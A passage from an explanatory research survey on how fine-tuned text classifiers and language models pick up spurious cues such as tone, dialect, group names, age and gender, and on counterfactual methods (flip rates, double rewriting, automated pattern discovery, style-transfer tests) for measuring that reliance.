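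Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data, in which they could set how reliable and how available each feature was. Each example has two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The core feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature's sign matches it at most that often. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 input values and added the two results. Raising the factor makes a feature more available but not more reliable. This is equivalent to repeating the feature or widening its range.

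When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some use of a correlated feature can be justified. The excess reliance on the shortcut grew with network depth and was small in networks without nonlinear units.

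They also derived the trade-off mathematically for a simplified network with one nonlinear layer. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its average from zero under either label, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's, which is the ratio of the two μ values. The derivation needs several approximations, so the exact threshold may not hold for BERT.

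Images gave similar results. When the colours of a circle and a square in one picture indicated different labels, the network relied more on the larger shape, even if its colour was less reliable. Hermann and colleagues did no experiments with text, but a formal tone resembles a large shape in that it shows up in the verbs, the linking words and the lack of contractions.

In Zhou and colleagues' two rewritten datasets, every cue did less harm to BERT as λ fell, which fits the predictivity part of this account. But predictivity can't explain why some cues did more harm than others at a given λ, because they all had the same probabilities. The difference between "honestly" and its synonyms fits availability, since the synonym cue requires BERT to learn 15 phrases instead of one.

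A cue in the beer reviews provides a stronger test of whether availability matters. Zhou and colleagues joined each review of a beer's palate to a review of another beer's aroma with the same rating, so at λ = 1.0 the opinion of the aroma predicted the palate rating perfectly. "Honestly" is far less predictive, since a classifier that used it alone would get only 40% of the Yelp training set right, as with tone. Yet "honestly" lowered BERT's macro F1 by 0.310, while the aroma cue lowered it by 0.211. One would expect this if availability matters, because judging whether someone liked the aroma is as hard as judging whether they liked the palate. The tasks differ, though, and palate ratings seem easier to predict in general.

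The inserted dates give mixed evidence that repetition widens the gap. With the larger embedding model at rank 1, filling a tenth of a text with dates raised the gap from about 4 points to 11.5, but at rank 64 it raised the gap only from 3.6 to 4.0 points.

It is harder to explain why place names barely affected the Llama models. Llama can surely distinguish countries from cities at least as well as BERT can, and in Go Emotions the two kinds of place predicted the emotion exactly as well as formal and casual language did. If a cue's availability depended only on whether a model can recognise it, the place names should have caused a much larger drop than 0.01 or 0.02. Perhaps pretraining has made Llama good at discounting sentences irrelevant to the question. Or perhaps training with LoRA on 1,619 texts reaches a solution based on the emotion before it connects 150 country names with one another,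 while a change of style is noticeable from the first few examples.

Researchers can too easily give explanations of this kind if they infer a cue's availability from the drop in accuracy. They would need to measure availability beforehand, for example with a probe on the model's vectors before any fine-tuning on the main task. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kasa and colleagues report such a probe.

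This explanation also applies to the age and gender prompts. Those cues were perfectly predictive in the fully reversed design, so if a classifier still doesn't use them, they must be very hard to extract, at least from a frozen encoder's vectors.

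## Demographic cues that do appear in the text

The age and gender prompts left almost nothing in the text for a classifier to use, but real texts do contain demographic information. A text can mention a group, such as Muslims. Its author can write in a dialect such as African American English, where "She at the library studying" means she is there now. Or the author can write standard English with wording that is slightly more common among, say, older people or women.

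An explicit mention of a group usually identifies the people a text is about, while dialect and habits of wording point to its author. A program with a list of group names can find nearly all explicit mentions. Dialect is easy to recognise when a text contains one of its typical constructions, such as the double negative in "I ain't bothering nobody", but many short texts contain none. Habits of wording differ in how often they occur, so a single sentence rarely shows them, and even a trained model makes many mistakes.

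### Identity mentions in toxicity detection

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on about 269,000 of them. The data also records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Black, Muslim or female. Crossing the identities with the two labels gives 16 groups. After full training, BERT got 92.6% of all test comments right but only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa got 55.7% in its worst group, although it had ignored several cues that BERT used in natural language inference.

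The classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly labeled 60.1% of the non-toxic comments that mention Muslims and 44.0% of those that mention Black people. It therefore flagged more than half of the non-toxic comments mentioning Black people as toxic.

The correlation behind these errors is much weaker than a planted one. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset in which people labelled each text's toxicity and target, 74.9% of the texts targeting Black people are toxic, compared with 38.3% of those with no target. A group name is easy to detect but only moderately predictive of toxicity.

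To check whether the classifiers used ethnic, religious and racial group names, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o edit them out. BERT's probability for "toxic" fell by an average of 52 points when GPT-4o removed these names, and by 67 points when it removed insults such as "idiot". But if a comment contained several suspicious patterns, the edit removed them together, so part of the 52-point drop may be due to a missing insult. Ravuru and Srivastava call such figures upper bounds. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of their ten patterns still affected BERT.

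They then froze the encoder and retrained only the last layer, on data in which each pattern was equally common under both labels. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8% for BERT and 72.1% for RoBERTa, and BERT's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Evidently the encoder's vectors already contained much of the information needed to tell harmless comments from toxic ones, but the original last layer gave too much weight to identity.

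Reducing that weight can make a classifier miss more toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried training the classifier alongside a small model restricted to the cues. When they gave the small model patterns that included group names instead of a list of insults, the classifier became more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities.

Low accuracy on a group can also have causes other than the group's name. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests large language models on hate speech. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When only the group named in a statement changed, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that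 members of the group have reclaimed, and the benchmark has such items only for some groups. Harmless CivilComments posts about Black people may be harder to classify than average for similar reasons, since many presumably discuss or quote racism.

Changing only the name avoids this problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tried it on toxic-bert, a publicly available BERT fine-tuned to detect toxicity. The sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68 for toxicity, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. Ghimire picked this single pair for a teaching tool, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how common it is.

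### Retraining on swapped group names

Wessel (2025), in *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection*, used swaps of this kind as training data for detecting biased sentences in the news. His method, BiasAdapt, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to find words tied to one of six categories (gender, origin, religion, politicians' names, political affiliation and occupation) and suggest replacements from an opposing group, such as "she" for "he". He generated up to three altered versions of each sentence and kept the original label, which expanded the dataset from 3,673 to 14,659 sentences.

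Wessel trained one RoBERTa model on the original data and another on the expanded data, then tested both on 1,900 sentences, half of them biased. He computed an F1 score for each group within a category and measured reliance on spurious cues by the variance of those scores. The variance fell in four of the six categories and stayed the same in the other two, to the precision he reports.

| Category | Average F1, original data | Average F1, expanded data | Gap between best and worst group, original | Gap, expanded | Variance |
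|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Fell |
| Politicians' names | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Fell |
| Political affiliation | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Fell |
| Occupation | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Fell |
| Origin | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Same |
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.11 | Same |

The gender result shows why low variance alone is a poor measure. After retraining, the classifier did equally badly on sentences about men, women and non-binary people, scoring 0.54 on each. Political affiliation is the clearest success, because the gap between groups narrowed and every group's score rose.

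Some labels may be wrong after gender words are swapped. Wessel argues that "He lacks the toughness for leadership" is still biased if "she" replaces "he", but concedes that "She is caring and nurturing" may lose its stereotype when it is about a man. A person's gender can therefore be part of the evidence for a media bias label, and keeping the label after a swap that removes this evidence teaches the classifier errors. Such errors could be numerous, because GPT-3.5 replaced more gender words than words of any other kind (1,469 of 4,906).

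### Dialect in hate-speech detection

The standard result on dialect comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019), which found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. A 2026 review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, notes that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, also in 2019, found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

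Unlike a planted cue, dialect may have affected the labels. Sap et al. also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, and these annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels were therefore probably mistakes about the dialect. A classifier that copies such mistakes is scored as correct on any test set labeled by the same kind of annotators, so the usual accuracy figures understate the problem.

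Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't solve the problem. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers still produced more false positives on tweets in African American English than on tweets in standard English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt made the language models label tweets in it as hateful or offensive more often, whereas Sap et al.'s human annotators did so less often when told the dialect.

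Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The African American English tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.279, compared with 0.148 for the standard English ones, and their score for identity hate was nearly nine times as high. The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Ghimire acknowledges. An earlier model had labelled the tweets by dialect, and it gave a 90% likelihood of African American English to a tweet consisting only of "Smh", an internet abbreviation for "shaking my head". Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. If one set contained more swearing, its toxicity scores would be higher even if dialect had no effect on the classifier.

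Emotion classifiers have a similar problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares tweets with few and many features of the dialect. One classifier, SpanEmo, had a false positive rate of 25% on tweets with few features and 60% on tweets with many. The best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in tweets with many features, and joy less often.

Comparing versions of the same text can separate the effect of dialect from that of subject matter. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts with 17,479 real tweets in the dialect. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into the dialect. Six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters classified the sentiment of the versions. Depending on the model, the label differed between the original and the standard English translation for 15% to 53% of tweets.

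Some of those differences could come from translations that changed the meaning, so the study recalculated agreement using only tweets where the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and native speakers judged the back-translation natural. For Gemma 3, agreement between dialect and standard English rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so bad translations seem to explain little of that model's inconsistency. All six models are general-purpose, though, and nobody had trained them on data that linked dialect to sentiment, so the experiment measures associations they already had.

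### A mention and a dialect compared

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) added explicit and implicit cues to the same 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful. The explicit cue was a phrase such as "The Indian person said" placed before the sentence. For the implicit cue, Llama 3 8B, the model Wan and colleagues used as their injector, rewrote the sentence in a dialect. Four language models, now well out of date, then classified the sentences as hateful or not. The table gives the share of sentences whose classification changed for two of the five ethnicities.

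| Classifier | African American, mention | African American, dialect | British, mention | British, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Malik and colleagues call the mention explicit and the dialect implicit, and conclude that models are generally more brittle to implicit markers. This appears to contradict Wan and colleagues' results for BERT, which got 74.3% of the reversed test set right with the implicit gender cue but only 7.0% with the explicit word-choice cue.

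Much of the difference may come from rewriting rather than dialect. A mention adds a few words, while the dialect version replaces the whole sentence, and the experiment did not include an ordinary paraphrase for comparison. British dialect changed more classifications than African American dialect did for three of the four models, which would be surprising if prejudice against a group were the main cause. The rewriting also changed the meaning of some sentences. One hateful source sentence is about wanting to shoot children. The British version drops the threat to shoot anyone, and the speaker instead recommends a "good ol' fashioned British bashing". Llama 3 8B changed its answer to "not hateful", though either answer is defensible for the rewritten sentence.

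Human translation has similar problems. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that the crowd workers who translated one set of paired tweets were instructed to change vocabulary and formality along with dialect. On these pairs, a classifier that reacts to formality would appear to react to dialect.

### How well age and gender show in natural writing

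Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers on weighted word counts or embeddings to recognise author traits in texts that people wrote themselves. The average F1 for gender was 0.694, where random guessing would score 0.495. For age group it was 0.351, where random guessing would score 0.244, which suggests there were about four age groups. Age and gender are thus detectable in natural writing, but the classifiers were often wrong.

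Even these modest scores may overstate how much style reveals about the writer. The 710 gender texts appear to come from members of the US Congress, and word counts can reflect the subjects that men and women there tend to write about. Gender would probably be harder to recognise if all the texts were on the same subject.

Sourati and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish the texts under neutral prompts, such as requests to rephrase or correct the grammar. On the rewritten texts, the same classifiers scored 0.623 for gender and 0.260 for age. Rewriting removed about a third of the signal above chance for gender and 85% of it for age. The classifiers' errors also skewed toward labelling the rewritten texts as the work of older people and men.

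This helps explain why age and gender are difficult to plant by rewriting. The original texts show these traits only faintly, and the injector tends to make all texts more alike in style. However, Sourati and colleagues used classifiers trained on the original texts. A classifier trained on the rewritten texts might find traces that these missed, so 0.260 may underestimate how well age could still be recovered.

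In a real dataset, an implicit cue would be weaker still, because the trait wouldn't match the label perfectly. Suppose older authors wrote 70% of the true texts and 30% of the false ones, and a model predicted the author's age group correctly 70% of the time. The predicted age group would match the label in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

### Language models writing as a member of a group

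An injector could plant a stronger cue by reproducing how a group writes without exaggerating it. The evidence so far suggests that language models tend to exaggerate the writing style of some groups and understate that of others. The failed age and gender rewrites are the clearest example of understatement.

Dialect prompts can produce exaggerated cues. In Malik and colleagues' examples, "I would put it back in after the procedure" becomes, for an African American speaker, "Ah'ma put it back in, fo sho, after dat procedure, ya hear me?" and continues with a complaint that the source doesn't contain. The British version of another sentence starts with "Blimey, mate" and later uses "innit". Malik and colleagues checked random samples as native speakers and considered the dialect reasonable in most cases, but the printed examples read more like caricature, with a stock phrase in nearly every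 clause.

A caricature of a dialect may affect a classifier less than the real dialect does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work in which synthetic versions of the dialect, made by rules or by language models, underestimated the effect of real dialect. This may be because injectors add catchphrases and odd spellings but leave out some of the grammar. In the 2026 study, grammatical constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the models' preference for standard English most strongly. All six models preferred a standard continuation even after a passage in dialect, so a model that gets no instruction about dialect will probably remove it.

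Newer models may write dialect better. Three native speakers judged 2,000 examples from the Gemini 3 Flash translations. All three agreed on whether the text was natural for 87.0% of the real tweets and 79.6% of the back-translated ones. These figures measure agreement, not the share judged natural, but the lower agreement on back-translated tweets suggests that the naturalness of the model's dialect was harder to judge.

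Language models also imitate individual authors imperfectly. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author resembled one another but remained distinguishable from the author's own texts. It also cites evidence that language models struggle to reproduce the subtler habits of ordinary writers from a short prompt alone.

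A planted cue can be highly recoverable without resembling the group it is supposed to represent. Researchers could check for this by training one probe on real texts by older and younger people and another on the injector's imitations. If the first probe recognises the imitations about as well as real texts, the injector has reproduced at least part of the group's style. If only the second probe recognises them, the injector has invented its own version of that style. If neither does, the injector has changed the text too little to matter.

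### A fair test of implicit cues

To find out whether classifiers resist implicit cues, researchers would need to compare an implicit cue with an explicit one that a model can recover equally well from the text. They could start with reviews of one kind of product by people whose ages are on record. They would then train a probe with the same encoder as the main classifier to tell older authors from younger ones, using people who appear nowhere else in the experiment. Suppose the probe is right 70% of the time.

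The researchers would then weaken an explicit cue to the same level. If a probe recognises formal and informal rewrites 95% of the time, choosing the tone at random in five of every nine texts would lower that to 70%, since (4 × 95% + 5 × 50%) / 9 = 70%. But the tone would then be obvious in some texts and absent in others, whereas age would be faint in most. The researchers could match the cues better by making every text only slightly formal or informal, and checking that the probe's confidence has a similar spread for both cues.

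The next step would be to train one classifier on reviews in which age correlates with the rating and another on reviews in which tone does, then test each on reviews with the correlation reversed. Each classifier also needs a control with no correlation between cue and label, because a language model has processed only the formal and informal texts.

A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. Assume that the cue and the genuine evidence each contribute a score with the usual bell-shaped noise, that the two kinds of noise are independent, and that training weights both scores in the best way for the training data. Let Φ(*t*) be the classifier's ordinary accuracy and Φ(*c*) the recoverability of the cue, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Then

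accuracy on the reversed test set = Φ((*t*² − *c*²) / √(*t*² + *c*²))

With an ordinary accuracy of 75%, the formula gives these values.

| Recoverability of the cue | Accuracy on the reversed test set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 55% | 74% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 95% | 10% |

The classifier loses about one point when a probe recognises the cue 55% of the time, and 65 points when the probe recognises it 95% of the time. Under these assumptions, a classifier with no special resistance to implicit cues could show both BERT's small loss under the gender prompts and its collapse under simple or complex word choice. Real training doesn't weight evidence ideally, so the exact values matter less than how steeply the loss rises as cues become easier to recognise.

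If age and tone both lowered accuracy to about 58%, the effect of a cue would depend on how well it can be recovered from the text, not on whether anyone had named it. If accuracy stayed near 75% with age but fell with tone, the classifier would be robust to the implicit cue.

Age is harder to separate from style because older people tend to write more formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models misjudge authors' ages, deals with this by using texts that go against the stereotype. The same approach would work here, since including enough informal older authors and formal younger ones would prevent the age probe from succeeding by detecting formality. The probe would probably score lower, and the explicit cue would have to be weakened further to match.

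The test sets would also need to be fairly large. With 200 test texts per cue, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 58% is about 5 points, so a real difference of that size could easily go unnoticed. With 2,500 texts per cue, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

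## Counterfactual test sets for a classifier already trained

Researchers can also leave the training data alone, rewrite only the test texts, and compare an existing classifier's predictions on the two versions of each text. This tests a classifier that people may already be using, with whatever cues its training data contained, and researchers don't need access to that data. Ghimire tested toxic-bert this way on a single pair of sentences, one with "Christian" and the other with "Muslim".

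### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

Some edits change a cue but not the correct label, such as making a favourable beer review more formal. If the prediction changes, the classifier was responding to the tone or to something that changed with it. Other edits change the evidence for the label, such as replacing "great" with "awful". The correct label then changes too, and a classifier that still gives the old label is wrong. Researchers need both kinds of edit, because a classifier that labels every review favourable would look robust to tone if they tested it only on the first kind.

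Two early projects relied on people to make edits that change the label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The revised review had to stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and another put sceptical quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". The set has 2,440 reviews, each with one revision.

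The researchers trained a Bi-LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, on the original reviews. It classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. A revised review keeps the genre, the actors and most of the wording of the original, so a classifier that relies on these will tend to give the old label. The same network trained on revised reviews scored 89.1% on revised reviews but 62.5% on originals, as one would expect if the cues in each set mislead in the other. The 89.1% also suggests that the editors made the opinions more obvious than they had been. "Counterfactually augmented" training data combines the original and revised reviews, and the network trained on it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revisions.

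BERT lost less accuracy than the Bi-LSTM on film reviews, but in natural language inference, Kaushik and colleagues found that its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on SNLI pairs with a revised premise. These pairs are a severe test because the workers kept each hypothesis and wrote new premises to fit the other two labels. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis gives all three versions the same label, so it is right on exactly one. A hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly. It would get both revised versions of those pairs wrong and one of the two right for the other 31%, so its accuracy on the revised premises would be about 16%.

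Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that dataset creators make such edits themselves. A contrast set is a small group of texts close to one test example, usually with a different correct label. One example pairs photographs with a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other, which becomes false if "two" is changed to "three" or the dogs to cats. The researchers score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every item right. This measure is demanding, because a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of a set of four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). They built contrast sets for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25% lower than on the original test sets. They also caution that a model can do well on contrast sets and still have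 faults, since nobody can label every possible variation of a text.

In 2020, some researchers thought it would be very hard to automate edits that change the label, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. Language models can now make many of these edits, though they make mistakes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) includes a review in which GPT-4o changed "worst movie" to "best movie" but kept the reviewer's remark about kindly giving the film a 2 instead of a 1. Human editors also leave evidence of the original label in the text. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that several features can determine a label, and that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of them. In training data, the unchanged features would then seem uninformative even though they are real evidence.

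*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used language models to make larger and looser edits. Training on the edited texts improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings more than training on edits written by people. In a test set, though, larger edits make it harder to tell which change affected the prediction.

### Flip rate and average change

For edits that should keep the label, researchers can measure the effect in two ways. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the predicted label differs between the two versions. The average change uses *p*, the classifier's probability for one chosen label, and averages the difference over *n* pairs:

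flip rate = (pairs with different predicted labels) / *n*

average change = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(edited text) − *p*(original text)]

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a message is true, and predicts "true" when this is above 0.5. A researcher makes 100 informal messages formal and gets the following results. (The numbers are invented.)

| Messages | Probability of "true" before | Probability after | Predicted label |
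|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Changes to "true" |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Changes to "false" |
| 62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Stays "true" |

The flip rate is 38%. The average change is only (20 × 0.30 − 18 × 0.30) / 100 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points, because the rises and falls almost cancel out. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that tone hardly matters, although more than a third of the predictions changed. The average absolute change, which ignores direction, is 11.4 points.

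Formality could have opposite effects on different texts, for example by raising the score of a message about a police statement and lowering that of a message from an eyewitness. Some predictions may also flip for reasons unrelated to tone, because almost any paraphrase will change some predictions that were close to 0.5. If changing the tone flipped the predictions for 38 of 100 messages, and ordinary paraphrases flipped 30 of the same 100, tone would account for perhaps 8 of the 38 flips. A flip rate therefore needs a control that uses generic rewrites, which Malik and colleagues' comparison of mentions and dialects lacked.

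The flip rate can also miss an effect. If the scores of all 100 messages rose from 0.60 to 0.75, the average change would be 15 points, but the flip rate would be zero. The same shift would flip many predictions in a set of harder texts, where more scores start just below 0.5.

### Rewriting twice

Both measures attribute the whole difference to the intended property, even if the rewrite changed other things. Reber and colleagues partly correct for this by rewriting every text twice. They developed the method for reward models, which score a language model's answers and help developers train it, but it applies to any model that assigns a number to a text.

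Researchers tested the method on a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that do. When asked to change only the beginning of a review, GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The table shows a reward model's scores for two reviews (higher is better).

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" | Vowel, −7.6 | No vowel, −5.6 | Vowel, −5.6 |
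| "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles" | No vowel, −5.2 | Vowel, −5.2 | No vowel, −5.1 |

If we compare each original with its rewrite, the version with a vowel scores 2.0 lower for the first review and the same for the second. The typing errors cause this difference, but a vowel seems to lower the score by a full point on average. If we compare each rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, the differences are 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. Both versions have correct spelling, so spelling no longer affects the comparison. GPT-4o also turned the girlfriend in the second review into an ex-girlfriend, but this doesn't affect the comparison either, because both rewrites have this change.

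In general, let *R*(*y*) be the score of a text *y*, Re(*y*, 1) a rewrite of it that has the property, and Re(*y*, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. The difference for one text is

δ = *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) if the original has the property

δ = *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

The estimate is the average of δ over all texts. Reber and colleagues prove that it is correct on average under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. GPT-4o corrects spelling whether it is adding a vowel or removing one, so those corrections satisfy this assumption. Changes of tone may violate it. If formal rewrites are regularly longer than informal ones, as in the Sydney example, the two versions will differ in length however often the text goes through the model, and the estimate will combine the effects of formality and length.

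The other assumption is that a side effect adds the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the property. This can't hold exactly when the score is a probability. Correcting the spelling might raise it from 0.50 to 0.60, but can't raise 0.95 by as much. Using the classifier's scores before the softmax function would reduce the problem.

As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly misleading. They also used the method to test whether lengthening a review made a DistilBERT sentiment classifier more likely to predict that it was positive. They selected sets of 9,374 film reviews in which length and sentiment were correlated to different degrees. When the correlation was strong, simply comparing long and short reviews suggested a large effect. The estimate from one rewrite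 was close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while the estimate from two rewrites was stable near zero. One rewrite would have been nearly good enough for this classifier, but rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60, so there is little reason to skip the second rewrite.

The dialect tweets that Gemini 3 Flash translated into standard English and back would also suit this method. Comparing the two translations with each other would cancel out the effect of any changes that Gemini makes in both directions.

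### Finding a classifier's cues automatically

Rewriting twice still tests only properties that a researcher already suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, also searches for the cues. For natural language inference, they gave GPT-4o 5,000 examples from MultiNLI in batches of 40, without the labels, and asked it for superficial patterns. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the premise and the hypothesis share more than two words. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after they removed duplicates and code that didn't match its description.

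They then tested whether each pattern occurred with one label more often than chance would explain. A pattern had to pass on 70% of the examples and again on the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They kept the ten passing patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision. They also screened each pattern using examples that contain it but have a different correct label from its usual one. A classifier that still gives the usual label unusually often on these examples may be relying on the pattern. All ten patterns passed this screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

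Next, GPT-4o made small edits that removed a pattern while keeping the relation between premise and hypothesis. The Python code checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the label still applied. Rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava then measured the average change in the probability of the associated label. They counted a pattern as confirmed if the probability fell by more than 3 points and the fall was statistically significant.

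The table shows their results. The changes appear to be for BERT, averaged over three training runs.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both |
| More than 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both |
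| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
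| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The first three patterns are versions of one cue, so "nine of ten" for BERT and "six of ten" for RoBERTa overstate the number of separate cues found. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 2.86 to the word "never" in their introduction, but in their detailed results it belongs to a list of 21 negation words.

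They conclude that neither classifier uses the last pattern, which has the strongest link with its label. The evidence doesn't support this for BERT. The average fall of 7.4 points is larger than for two patterns that they did confirm, but they had only 27 pairs and put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at 34%. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are more convincing, because both classifiers processed the same edited examples and RoBERTa's average change was less than 3 points on the three patterns confirmed only for BERT. But the test uses averages and they don't report flip rates, so opposite changes could have cancelled out.

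Edits that accidentally change the label are a more serious concern. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that 5 no longer clearly fitted their label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". Suppose one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the classifier correctly lowers its probability of contradiction from 0.9 to 0.2. The average probability would then fall by 7 points, about as much as in several of the confirmed effects. Such edits can't easily explain the patterns that only BERT reacted to, but they could explain part of the effect of negation words, which both BERT and RoBERTa reacted to. Ravuru and Srivastava regard the five cases as borderline and note that a more lenient reviewer would accept them all.

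An edit can also pass the code check without removing the cue. In the paper's example, a hypothesis states that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take a certain form, because no one knows how to build it. GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" do so because the style is unknown. The word "cannot" isn't among the 21 negation words, so the code counts the negation as removed. If BERT treats "cannot" like the listed words, the test underestimates how much BERT relies on negation. As in the toxicity experiment, one edit can also remove several patterns, and the temple edit removed four of the ten.

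Sentiment classification served as a control. The pipeline found patterns such as "superb" and "terrible", which are strongly linked to the label because they express it. When GPT-4o replaced these words but kept the opinion, BERT's probabilities changed by an average of 0.67 points on IMDb and 0.26 on SST-2, and none of the 13 tested patterns passed. Small edits by GPT-4o therefore don't lower a classifier's probabilities by themselves, at least when the task is easy.

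### News in another publisher's style

Python code can't easily detect a style, so researchers have to choose in advance which style to test. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) did this for fake news detectors in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*. They trained each detector on ordinary articles, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the real test articles "using the style of" the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and the fake ones using the style of CNN. If a detector had learned that sensational writing means fake news, both changes would mislead it.

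The experiments used three datasets: PolitiFact (450 political articles), GossipCop (7,916 articles about celebrities) and Labeled Unreliable News, or LUN (7,500 articles). The table gives macro F1 in percent on the original and restyled test articles.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
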